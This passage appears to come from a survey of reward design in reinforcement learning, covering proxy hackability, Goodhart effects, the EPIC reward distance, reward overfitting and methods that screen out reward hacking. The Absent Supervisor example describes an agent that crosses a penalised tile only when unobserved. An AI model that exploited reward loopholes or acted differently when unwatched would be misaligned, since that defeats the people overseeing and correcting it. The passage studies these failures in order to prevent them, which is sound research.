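Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return in a task that never ends, which again does not change the best policy. This no longer holds if the agent can end the episode. In the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, with 50 for the goal and −1 per step, an agent ten steps from the goal earns 40 without discounting by walking straight there. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each step, walking straight there earns 60, but wandering and reaching the goal on the hundredth and last step earns 150. Subtracting a constant gives the agent more incentive to end the episode by any means available. Step costs gave the language models trained by Çağatan and Zhao the same incentive when they learned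 to drown early.

Adding a constant c to every reward can also affect learning in a task that never ends. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. With γ = 0.99, lowering every reward by 0.05 is equivalent to a potential of 5 everywhere. By Wiewiora's result, that is the same as starting every Q estimate 5 points higher, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' explanation of why negative rewards made their Q-learners explore.

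### The discount factor can make a reward invalid

Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.3 per step, or walk k steps for nothing and earn 1 per step from then on. An agent at the water in Hungry Thirsty faces roughly this choice under the expert's reward of 0.3 for being only hungry and 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, if one ignores the return of thirst. Staying is worth 0.3/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᵏ/(1 − γ), so walking is better only if

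γᵏ > 0.3

For food three steps away, γ must exceed about 0.67. For food nine steps away, it must exceed about 0.87.

| Discount factor | Longest walk that is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step |
| 0.7 | 3 steps |
| 0.8 | 5 steps |
| 0.9 | 11 steps |
| 0.99 | 119 steps |

A designer who tested this reward with γ = 0.8 and food three steps away would find nothing wrong with it. But if the food were nine steps away, the best policy would be to stay put. Whether the reward is valid therefore depends on the map and on the discount factor, which designers often treat as part of the algorithm.

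Raising the discount factor can also make a valid reward invalid. The faulty reward in Marklund and colleagues' example gives 1 per step at the stepping stone and 20 for each visit to the goal, with a 100-step wait between visits. With γ = 0.9, staying at the stepping stone forever is worth 10, so the agent moves on to the goal. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and repeated trips to the goal are worth about 32, so the agent never leaves.

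### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Designers often cannot write down what they want, so they have to use a proxy reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. An agent that switched from the policy with the higher true reward to the other would gain proxy reward and lose true reward.

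In one published example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable because the kitchen is worth no more than either of them. Small differences in value can also matter. Rewarding all three rooms equally is unhackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

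These safe cases assume that the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it can act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can rank two policies in the wrong order. The first cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and does nothing else. The second cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy score (0.6 against 0.5), but the second has the higher true value (1.5 against 0.6).

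Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any random policy, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same score or rank them exactly as the true reward does. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless one of those two conditions holds, some trade-off raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and random policies can make trade-offs of any size. For the same reason, restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help. For any finite set of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that neither scores them all the same nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

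*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier theorem, which says that two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if they differ by any combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Together, the two theorems imply that a useful proxy has a complete guarantee only if it differs from the true reward in no other way.

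The hackability theorem covers only tasks with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that do not depend on earlier history. A more serious limit is that the definition of hackability includes every pair of policies, even ones that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent, which is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change, yet a policy that did so and left the plates dirty would be enough to make the proxy hackable. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

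*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines hacking more loosely, relative to a comparison policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a policy worse than the comparison policy. An imperfect proxy can therefore be optimised without hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward never does worse than the comparison policy.

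### Why a proxy can help at first and then do harm

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the path from an untrained policy to the best policy for a proxy reward in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies without randomness. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return rises as it moves in that direction.

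Suppose a robot divides 60 minutes among the kitchen, the bathroom and idling. The designer values a minute in the kitchen at 1 and a minute in the bathroom at 2, but the proxy reward is 2 per minute in the kitchen and 1 per minute in the bathroom. Idling is worth 0 under both.

| Stage | Kitchen | Bathroom | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
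| No idle time left | 40 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Best for the proxy | 60 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 60 |

At first, the proxy return rises fastest when idle minutes become kitchen minutes, which the designer also wants. When the idle time runs out, the policy has reached a face of the solid and has to change direction. After that, the proxy return can rise only if minutes move from the bathroom to the kitchen, and each minute moved lowers the designer's return by 1.

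In general, the true return rises at first if the two reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart. In the example they are 60 degrees apart, measured within the set of possible policies. Each time the route reaches a new face, it turns further from the proxy's direction and becomes more likely to lower the true return. This explains why the harm tends to come late in training and why closer proxies are safer.

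Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy could then be as much as φ + θ from the true reward, and if that sum is more than 90 degrees, the step might do harm. The rule is to stop before the first such step. In terms of returns, training should stop when

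gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

where the distance and the length are measured in the space of frequencies. In the robot example, the first stage follows the proxy exactly, and the second is at 60 degrees to it. With θ = 60 the sum for the second stage is 120 degrees, so training stops with 40 minutes in the kitchen and 20 in the bathroom, the best point on the route. A designer who wrongly put θ at 25 degrees would get a sum of 85, train to the end and lose 20 points of true return.

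The rule is cautious because it guards against every true reward within the angle. When Karwowski and colleagues tested it on small grids, trees and randomly generated tasks, it prevented a fall in true return every time, but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the true return on average, depending on the kind of task. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. They drew the rewards at random and solved the tasks almost exactly, so this figure does not measure how often it happens with rewards that people write. The falls were larger for more distant proxies and very slightly larger for higher discount factors (a correlation of only 0.07). In a large task, both θ and the frequencies would be hard to estimate.

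### EPIC, a distance between reward functions

A designer can check a proxy by training an agent on it, but a bad result may come from the training rather than the proxy, and a good result can hide errors in the proxy. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

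Gleave and colleagues therefore devised EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which compares two reward functions without training an agent. The first step removes shaping. To the reward for moving from s to s', EPIC adds γ times the average reward for moves out of s' and subtracts the average reward for moves out of s. If someone has raised the potential of s by 1, both the reward for the move and the average for moves out of s are 1 lower, so the change cancels. A further term removes constants. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, which removes scale, and converts it into a distance:

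√((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. On a three-by-three grid, a reward paid only at the goal and a shaped version of it look quite different, but the distance between them is 0. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, are 0.27 apart, even though they have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid a heavily penalized fall. Training an agent on the grid without slipping would not have revealed this difference.

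Gleave and colleagues proved that when the distance is small, the best policy for one reward also does well under the other. The loss is at most

16 × K × (typical size of the reward) × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

where K is at least 1 and grows if the sample under-represents moves that the best policies make. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, it is 1,600 times the size of the reward times the distance. If the rewards are all of similar size, two returns cannot differ by more than about 200 times that size, so the bound gives no information for distances above about 0.125.

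The sample of moves used to compare rewards also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it gave more reward than the goal. With moves sampled from a random agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a learned reward. But agents trained on Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for agents trained on the learned reward. Mixing in moves from an expert, which often got past the maze's wall, raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

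Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike any in the training data, where the learned values may be meaningless. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues criticise EPIC's guarantee because it covers only optimal policies. Their STARC distances bound the loss for any pair of policies, but computing them requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. EPIC avoids using this knowledge so that its results can carry over to new environments.

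### Best policies and trained agents

Most of these results describe the best policy for a reward, or an idealised training process that improves steadily towards it. In practice, the designer gets whatever policy the learner finds. Booth and colleagues trained DDQN and A2C agents on the same valid Hungry Thirsty reward, and the agents learned very different policies even though the best policy was the same for both. In the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, agents trained on the true reward averaged −6.59 in a new version of the maze, while agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons averaged −5.04. With nine runs each, this difference may be chance, but the best policy for the true reward could not score lower on that reward than another policy.

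Learners can also improve abruptly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite a simulated running task in which better optimisation produced a cartwheeling agent that far outscored earlier ones and broke the simulator. A guarantee about the best policy does not ensure faster learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that potential-based terms sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally, although they were easier to tune than ordinary shaping rewards because their scale mattered less. In experiments on planning problems, agents did not learn better from rewards with a sound theoretical basis.

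## Experiments that vary rewards, algorithms and settings in small simulated tasks

In simulated tasks, researchers can train thousands of agents with different rewards, algorithms or settings and score them all on the same task metric. The simplest experiments vary only the reward.

### Rewards for planning

Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, compared nine training signals on planning problems from nine domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the same PPO procedure, network and settings throughout. In each problem, an agent looks for a sequence of actions that achieves a set of sub-goals, such as delivering several parcels. A plan should achieve as many sub-goals as possible, and if two plans achieve the same number, the shorter is better. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over the domains and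 three runs.

| Training signal | What earns reward | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The final reward, plus shaping based on a standard estimate of the distance to the goal | 41.6% |
| Final reward | Sub-goals in place at the end | 40.4% |
| Change | Sub-goals gained at each step, minus those undone | 39.5% |
| Final reward with step cost | The final reward, minus a constant per step | 39.1% |
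| Change with decay | The change, plus a small advantage for short plans | 38.9% |
| Change with step cost | The change, minus a constant per step | 38.6% |
| New record | Only exceeding the highest number of sub-goals so far | 32.6% |
| Relative change | The change divided by the current number of sub-goals | 28.1% |
| Preference pairs | No reward. The agent learns from pairs of better and worse plans | 23.5% |

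Six of the nine signals finished within three percentage points of each other, and Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the choice of shaping had a limited effect in this setting. The scores are close partly because the six signals are mathematically similar. If an agent earns 1 for each sub-goal it gains and loses 1 for each it undoes, its rewards add up to the final number of sub-goals minus the starting number. Without discounting, this reward therefore ranks the plans for a problem exactly as the final reward does. The other signals in the top six add only a step cost, a small advantage for short plans or potential-based shaping.

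The signals that differed more did worse. Dividing each change by the current number of sub-goals makes the reward invalid. An agent that goes from one sub-goal to two earns 1, and falling back to one costs it only 0.5, so it gains 0.5 each time it repeats the cycle. In Blocks, a domain about stacking blocks, agents trained on this reward solved 22.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 62.9 per cent for the final reward. (The scores don't reveal whether the agents actually went round this loop.)

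The new-record reward is closer to the intent, because its undiscounted total is the highest number of sub-goals the agent reaches minus the starting number, which matches the main objective. But it does not penalize undoing a sub-goal, and in the Transport domain agents trained on it solved 30.7 per cent of the problems, against 71.4 per cent with the final reward. The change with decay was the only signal meant to rank all plans as intended, including by length, and it did no better than simpler ones. Agents trained with potential-based shaping solved the most problems, but often with much longer plans. The researchers tested the agents on the same problems used in training, so the scores do not measure how well they would handle new ones.

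### Rewards for defending a network

A reward can be almost identical to the task metric and still train worse agents than a cruder reward. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) found an example in a simulated computer network of 2 to 50 machines. An attacker tries to take over another machine on 90 per cent of steps. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The metric is the highest number of machines compromised at any moment during a step, averaged over all steps, so it includes break-ins that the defender repairs before the step ends. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and order of play (attacker first, defender first or random). The table shows the average metric for each reward across all sizes and orders, and lower is better.

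| Reward per step | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.48 |
| −1 per compromised machine, minus costs for the defender's actions | 6.21 | 5.44 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 3.80 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 5.98 |

The reward of −1 per compromised machine is the metric with its sign reversed, except that it ignores break-ins repaired within the step. When the attacker moves first, a defender that restores a machine on every step ends each step with no compromised machines, which earns both the highest possible reward, 0, and the best possible score, 0.9. In the 50-machine network, all 25 PPO agents trained on +1 for a clean network learned an optimal policy. None of the 25 agents trained on −1 per compromised machine did, even though such a policy would also have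 maximized their reward, and their scores averaged 12.53.

The reward of −1 for a completely compromised network fails instead because total compromise becomes rare as the defender improves, which leaves the agent little to learn from.

The best reward sometimes depended on the algorithm. When the defender moved first, PPO agents averaged 0.27 compromised machines if they were rewarded +1 for a clean network, and 2.98 if they received −1 per compromised machine. DQN agents did better with the −1 reward, averaging 0.77 compromised machines compared with 2.12 for the +1 reward, but the uncertainty in the DQN results was large.

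Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a more detailed simulation with 13 machines, divided into user machines, enterprise machines and an operational group that contains the attacker's target, a server. The standard reward is dense. At each step it deducts 0.1 for a compromised user machine, 1 for a compromised enterprise machine and 10 for a successful attack on the server. It also deducts points for restoring machines. The sparse reward gives 1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still confined to the user group. The table compares PPO agents trained on each reward.

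| | Sparse reward | Standard dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5 per cent of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Successful attacks on the server, per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker held privileged access to an enterprise machine, per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Standard reward per step, average | −1.37 | −0.99 |

The sparse reward does slightly better than the dense reward on the average count, but its worst cases are worse. The count also gives a user's machine and the server equal weight. Bates and colleagues argue that real defenders could not accept a policy that protects the server by sacrificing enterprise machines, but an organisation that cared mainly about the server might prefer the dense reward.

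Bates and colleagues initially found that adding a constant to every reward had a large effect, although in theory it is harmless here because the agent cannot end an episode early. In the standard PPO program they used, the actor and critic share a limit on the size of each update. The critic's estimates start at zero, and a constant can move the returns far from there. The critic then needs large corrections, which use up most of the shared limit and leave little for the actor. After the researchers gave the actor and critic separate networks and limits and adjusted some settings, agents that could only scan and restore found the best policy in nearly every run with a fixed order of play, whatever the constant.

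### Rewards for moving an arm

Each episode in the network tasks begins in or near the desired state, so even an untrained defender soon earns the sparse reward. Bates and colleagues give this as one reason for their results and do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

Selder, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, trained 60 policies to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The arm starts each episode hanging down. A screen shows one of four colours, and the arm has four seconds to press the matching button. The reward combined up to three terms: a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the distance between the fingertip and the button, and a penalty for effort.

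| Terms in the reward | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| Bonus only | To press one of the four buttons, with aimless movements for the others |
| Bonus and effort | Not to move |
| Distance and effort | To touch buttons from the side or stop just below them |
| Bonus and distance | To press all four buttons, although with some distance formulas it used the wrong part of the finger for one |
| All three | To press all four buttons, if the weight on effort was suitable |

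Without the distance term, no policy succeeded more than 25 per cent of the time, and bonuses of 1, 8 and 50 all gave the same success rate. Increasing a bonus helps little when the agent rarely receives it. Without the bonus, the arm moved close to the button, which earned the distance reward, but did not press it.

The reward terms also affected one another. One version of the effort penalty discouraged rapid changes in the force at the joints. With this penalty, the arm pressed every button when the reward used the plain distance, but when it used the squared distance, the arm rested near the lower two buttons and never reached the upper two. Adding the effort penalty after choosing a distance formula could therefore make a working reward fail. The arm pressed only the nearest buttons or did not move when the weight on effort was too high, and it failed more often at one of the buttons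 when the weight was very low.

Selder and colleagues used a single task and body model. They trained one policy per reward function, so some of the smaller differences may come from the random seed. Testing one reward with such a model typically takes 12 to 72 hours, which makes repeated runs time-consuming.

### Reward overfitting

Designers usually tune a reward function by trial and error with one algorithm and one group of settings. Booth and colleagues asked whether the resulting reward function works only with that algorithm and those settings. They borrowed the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data well but do badly on new data. In their analogy, the reward function corresponds to the model, and learning contexts, such as the choice of algorithm and settings, to the data.

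Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of agents trained on reward r in the learning contexts D. Suppose a designer tunes a reward r₁ in the contexts D₁, which are part of a wider range D. The reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

For example, r₁ might score 90 with PPO, 20 with A2C and 10 with DDQN, while r₂ scores 80 with all three. A designer who tested only PPO would choose r₁, but its average over the three algorithms is 40, half that of r₂.

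This definition of overfitting is easy to satisfy because it requires only one alternative reward that does worse in D₁ and better overall. With thousands of alternatives, most rewards will probably have one. Measuring how much the ranking of rewards changes between contexts is therefore more informative than checking whether overfitting exists.

Booth and colleagues measured this in Hungry Thirsty. They gave each of the four numbers in the reward one of nine values from −1 to 1 and removed rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. For each reward and setting, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. They compared discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. The score was the number of sated steps over all of training, so it also reflected how fast the agents learned.

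Some rewards did well in one setting and badly in another, and [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] was among the most extreme cases. To check that this was not luck, the researchers trained 1,000 more agents on it in each setting. Agents averaged about 94,000 sated steps (47 per episode) with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, and about 12,600 (6 per episode) with γ = 0.99. This reward gives nothing extra for being at the water, so an agent with a low discount factor has no reason to stay there. With other rewards, a low discount factor can make an agent stay at the water instead of walking to distant food, which is why theory might suggest the opposite result.

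The best reward also changed with the setting, from [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] for γ = 0.99 to [−1, −1, 0, 1] for γ = 0.5. In further runs, Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for each setting with the top three from other settings. The setting's own best reward was significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

### How far the rankings agree

To compare whole rankings, Booth and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It takes every possible pair of reward functions and checks whether both settings put the same one ahead:

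τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If four rewards rank A, B, C, D in one setting and B, A, C, D in another, five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Booth and colleagues used a version called τ_b, which corrects for ties. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, the formula used for the last column of the table.

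| Contexts compared | Rewards | τ_b | Pairs in the same order, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
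| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Someone who knows which of two reward functions is better with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 can guess which is better with γ = 0.8 barely more accurately than by chance.

The comparison of algorithms used fewer rewards because a single run with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes. The 107 rewards came from experts in Booth and colleagues' user study, and all were valid in the easier layouts. The researchers trained ten agents per reward and algorithm for 5,000 episodes. Of the six pairs of algorithms, only PPO and A2C had a correlation clearly different from zero. Both are actor-critic methods that learn from their current policy's experience, and both did best with the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. In each of the other five pairs, the two algorithms did best with different rewards.

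The largest gap between algorithms was for the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], on which DDQN agents did well and A2C agents hardly ever ate. The gap shrank in the 30 further runs, as expected when the most extreme case is picked. DDQN's result fell from 232,055 to about 139,000 (90 per cent interval 94,790 to 182,944), while A2C's rose from 107 to about 15,000 (90 per cent interval up to 59,114).

Noise may also account for some of the low correlations. Each score averages only ten runs, so rewards of similar quality would swap ranks by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment with new seeds. The table has no comparison of two batches of runs in the same context, which would show how large this effect is. The individual cases that held up in further runs are therefore stronger evidence than the exact values of τ.

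Reward overfitting can make comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a researcher tunes a reward with one algorithm and then tests another on the same reward, the second may perform worse because the reward does not suit it. The same problem arises when a researcher removes part of an algorithm to see whether that part was useful. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one fixed reward that states the task and is used for evaluation, and another that the designer can tune for each algorithm as one of its settings.

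### Tuning rewards and settings together

Tuning the reward and the hyperparameters one after the other may miss the best combination if the best choice of each depends on the other. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) searched for both at once in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, using two nested loops. In the outer loop, a search program chooses the hyperparameters and the weights of the reward terms. In the inner loop, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent with those choices. The program then scores the agent on the task metric, which the agent never sees, and uses the score to choose the next combination.

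Training every candidate fully would take too much compute, so the search program, DEHB, trains many candidates for one ninth of the full training time, the promising ones for a third, and only the best for the full time. It creates new candidates by combining good ones.

Before searching, Dierkes and colleagues mapped how settings and reward weights interact in LunarLander, a task in which PPO has to land a probe as quickly as possible. Each map covered 100 values of one setting and 100 values of one weight, with ten runs for each of the 10,000 combinations. The settings were the discount factor, the learning rate and one that controls how much PPO relies on observed rewards rather than the critic's estimates. The best weight for approaching the landing pad changed greatly with the settings. The region of good combinations was also irregular, so a combination halfway between two good ones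 could fail. The best weight on speed depended less on the settings. The best weight on tilting hardly depended on them and was usually near zero.

The main experiments added three tasks. In Ant and Humanoid, a simulated robot should walk as far as possible, and in Wipe, a robot arm should clean a table. The starting values were published settings and default rewards, some of which other researchers had already tuned. Each kind of search had the same computing budget. Dierkes and colleagues ran every search five times and retrained the best configuration from each run with ten new seeds. The table gives the median task metric.

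| Task and algorithm | Starting values | Settings tuned | Reward tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 3273 | 4881 | 5284 | 6033 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4196 | 4826 | 4464 | 5433 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 132 | 108 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6785 | 8111 | 6706 | 8049 |
| LunarLander, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 194 | 175 | 177 |
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 265 | 287 | 234 |

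Tuning the reward and the training settings together helped most in Humanoid, the hardest of the walking tasks. With PPO, the gain from joint tuning (1,237) was larger than the sum of the separate gains (898). With SAC, the joint gain (2,760) was smaller than the sum (3,619), so the benefits of the two kinds of tuning partly overlapped. With SAC, tuning the reward helped more than tuning the settings, but with PPO it helped less, even though the task and the default reward were the same.

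In Ant, tuning the settings alone gave slightly better results than joint tuning with both algorithms (8282 against 8199 with SAC), and the difference was statistically significant with PPO. In LunarLander with SAC, tuning the reward alone was as good as joint tuning. In Wipe, nearly all the improvement came from the settings. Dierkes and colleagues still recommend joint tuning as standard practice, because it usually matched the better of the two separate searches and a designer with a new task does not know in advance which search will do better.

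Trying different reward weights may matter more than searching them carefully. When the program tuned the settings as before but picked the reward weights at random, the scores were 5913 on Humanoid with SAC and 134 on Wipe, close to those from the full search. The searches covered only three to seven weights per task and did not change the form of the reward.

The Wipe task also shows why the outer loop needs a separate metric. The default reward gives the arm credit for staying in contact with the table, so an arm that keeps touching a partly dirty table until time runs out can score higher than one that cleans it quickly. Agents from the joint search cleaned more than agents with only tuned settings (136 against 132) but received less of the default reward (127 against 134), so choosing between them by the default reward would have favored the agents that cleaned less.

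Dierkes and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of an agent's scores from their average in the outer loop, to favour agents that perform consistently. In Humanoid with SAC, this reduced the variation from 12 per cent of the average to 1 per cent, and the median score rose slightly, to 6103.

### Changing the learner while keeping the reward

A designer who cannot correct a faulty reward may be able to change how the agent learns from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a method that screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. The method works with algorithms that store past experience and train on it repeatedly, such as DDQN.

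The agent first trains on data that contains no hacks, and learns a Q function and a model that predicts rewards. When the reward for a later step differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a while on the stored experience alone, and the other on the stored experience plus the new step. The method then uses the original agent's reward model and Q function to estimate each copy's return. If the copy that learned from the new step has the lower estimated return, the method discards the step and restarts the episode. Otherwise, it stores the step as usual.

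In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, the agent loses 30 points for crossing a particular tile only if a supervisor is present. The agent first trains with the supervisor always there, so its reward model learns to predict a penalty for crossing. When the supervisor is later absent and the agent crosses without a penalty, the unexpected reward triggers a check. The copy of the agent that learns from this step crosses more often. Because the reward model still predicts a penalty for every crossing, this copy gets a lower score, and the method discards the step.

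Opryshko and colleagues tested the screening method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. They added a loophole to each robot's reward. For example, a robot arm meant to reach for a target could earn 50 extra points by holding still in one small region for 15 steps. Agents trained with ordinary algorithms exploited the loopholes. With the screening method, agents performed about as well on the task metric as agents trained directly on that metric.

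The initial data explains much of this success. In a simpler version, the researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the observed rewards, without screening. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Screening made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten agents with a frozen reward model scored below the worst agent trained on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, the screening method needed a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really watered, so that comparison was not fair. When the researchers tried the screening method without initial data in one gridworld, it did no better than the ordinary algorithm.

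The method therefore keeps the faulty reward but adds examples without hacks to convey the intent. Opryshko and colleagues collected the gridworld examples in versions with the loophole removed, which requires knowing the loophole. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they were unlikely to trigger the bonus.

An alternative is to penalise the agent for moving away from a policy known to be safe. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any strength of penalty would rank the best policy above both the safe starting policy and the hacking one. In Absent Supervisor, some strength worked for 40 to 100 per cent of seeds, depending on how they measured distance and added randomness to the policies. In Rocks and Diamonds, another gridworld, no strength worked for any seed, because a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack also prevented the agent from improving on the safe policy.

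Screening cannot correct for a harmful shortcut that is already rewarded in the initial data, because the reward model learns to predict that reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a racing boat that circles to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. The same should apply to an agent in Hungry Thirsty that gets 0.3 per step at the water, since it would receive that reward early and learn to expect it. Training with screening also took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the simulated robots.

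### Generalising from small simulations

An experiment on one small task can disprove a general assumption, such as that a reward that works with one capable algorithm will work with another, but it cannot show how often the assumption fails elsewhere. Booth and colleagues note that they studied a single task, with a metric that is unusually easy to write down. The size of the effect varies between tasks, since joint tuning was valuable in Humanoid and unnecessary in Ant, though both are walking robots in the same simulator.

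Seemingly minor details of a simulator can matter more than the choice of reward. In the 50-machine network, PPO agents trained with a reward of +1 for a clean network averaged 0.90 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first. When the order was random, so that the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, they averaged 26.98. The best of the 25 agents still reached 0.94, so a good policy existed, but most runs did not find it. The simulated attacker also followed a fixed strategy, whereas real attackers adapt and do not take turns.

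Agents can also depend on how a simulation looks. After the initial training, Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors shown in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, which changed only the visuals. Their method then became less reliable at detecting hacks. The networks had not previously been trained on such images and often predicted rewards incorrectly.

Simulators also give researchers information they would not have in the real world. Bates and colleagues could count every compromised machine at every moment, but a defender on a real network sees only part of the activity, and an attacker tries to hide the rest. A designer working on a real network would therefore have to use a less accurate metric to choose between rewards.

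Computing time limits how far researchers can check these results in larger tasks. Training ten agents on each of the 5,196 Hungry Thirsty rewards with just one of the neural-network algorithms would take 108 to 397 days of computing, at 3 to 11 minutes per run. A single search in Wipe took about 120 hours to try the equivalent of only 80 full training runs.

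## Experiments that vary how strongly and how long an agent is optimised

A mistake in a reward can go unnoticed when the agent is weak, so a designer needs to know what happens as the agent gets stronger, whether through a larger network, longer training, finer control or better sensors. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of how these changes affect the task metric, keeping each faulty reward fixed while varying the agent.

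### Nine faulty rewards

In the study's four simulated tasks, the agent steers a few self-driving cars among human-like drivers, sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward, which they used only for scoring, and one or more proxies to train on. Some proxies included the right terms but weighted them wrongly. Others replaced one concept with another, such as commute time with speed, or measured the right concept in only part of the task. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

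| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type | Fall in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Wrong weights | None |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Wrong weights | Sudden |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Wrong concept | Sudden |
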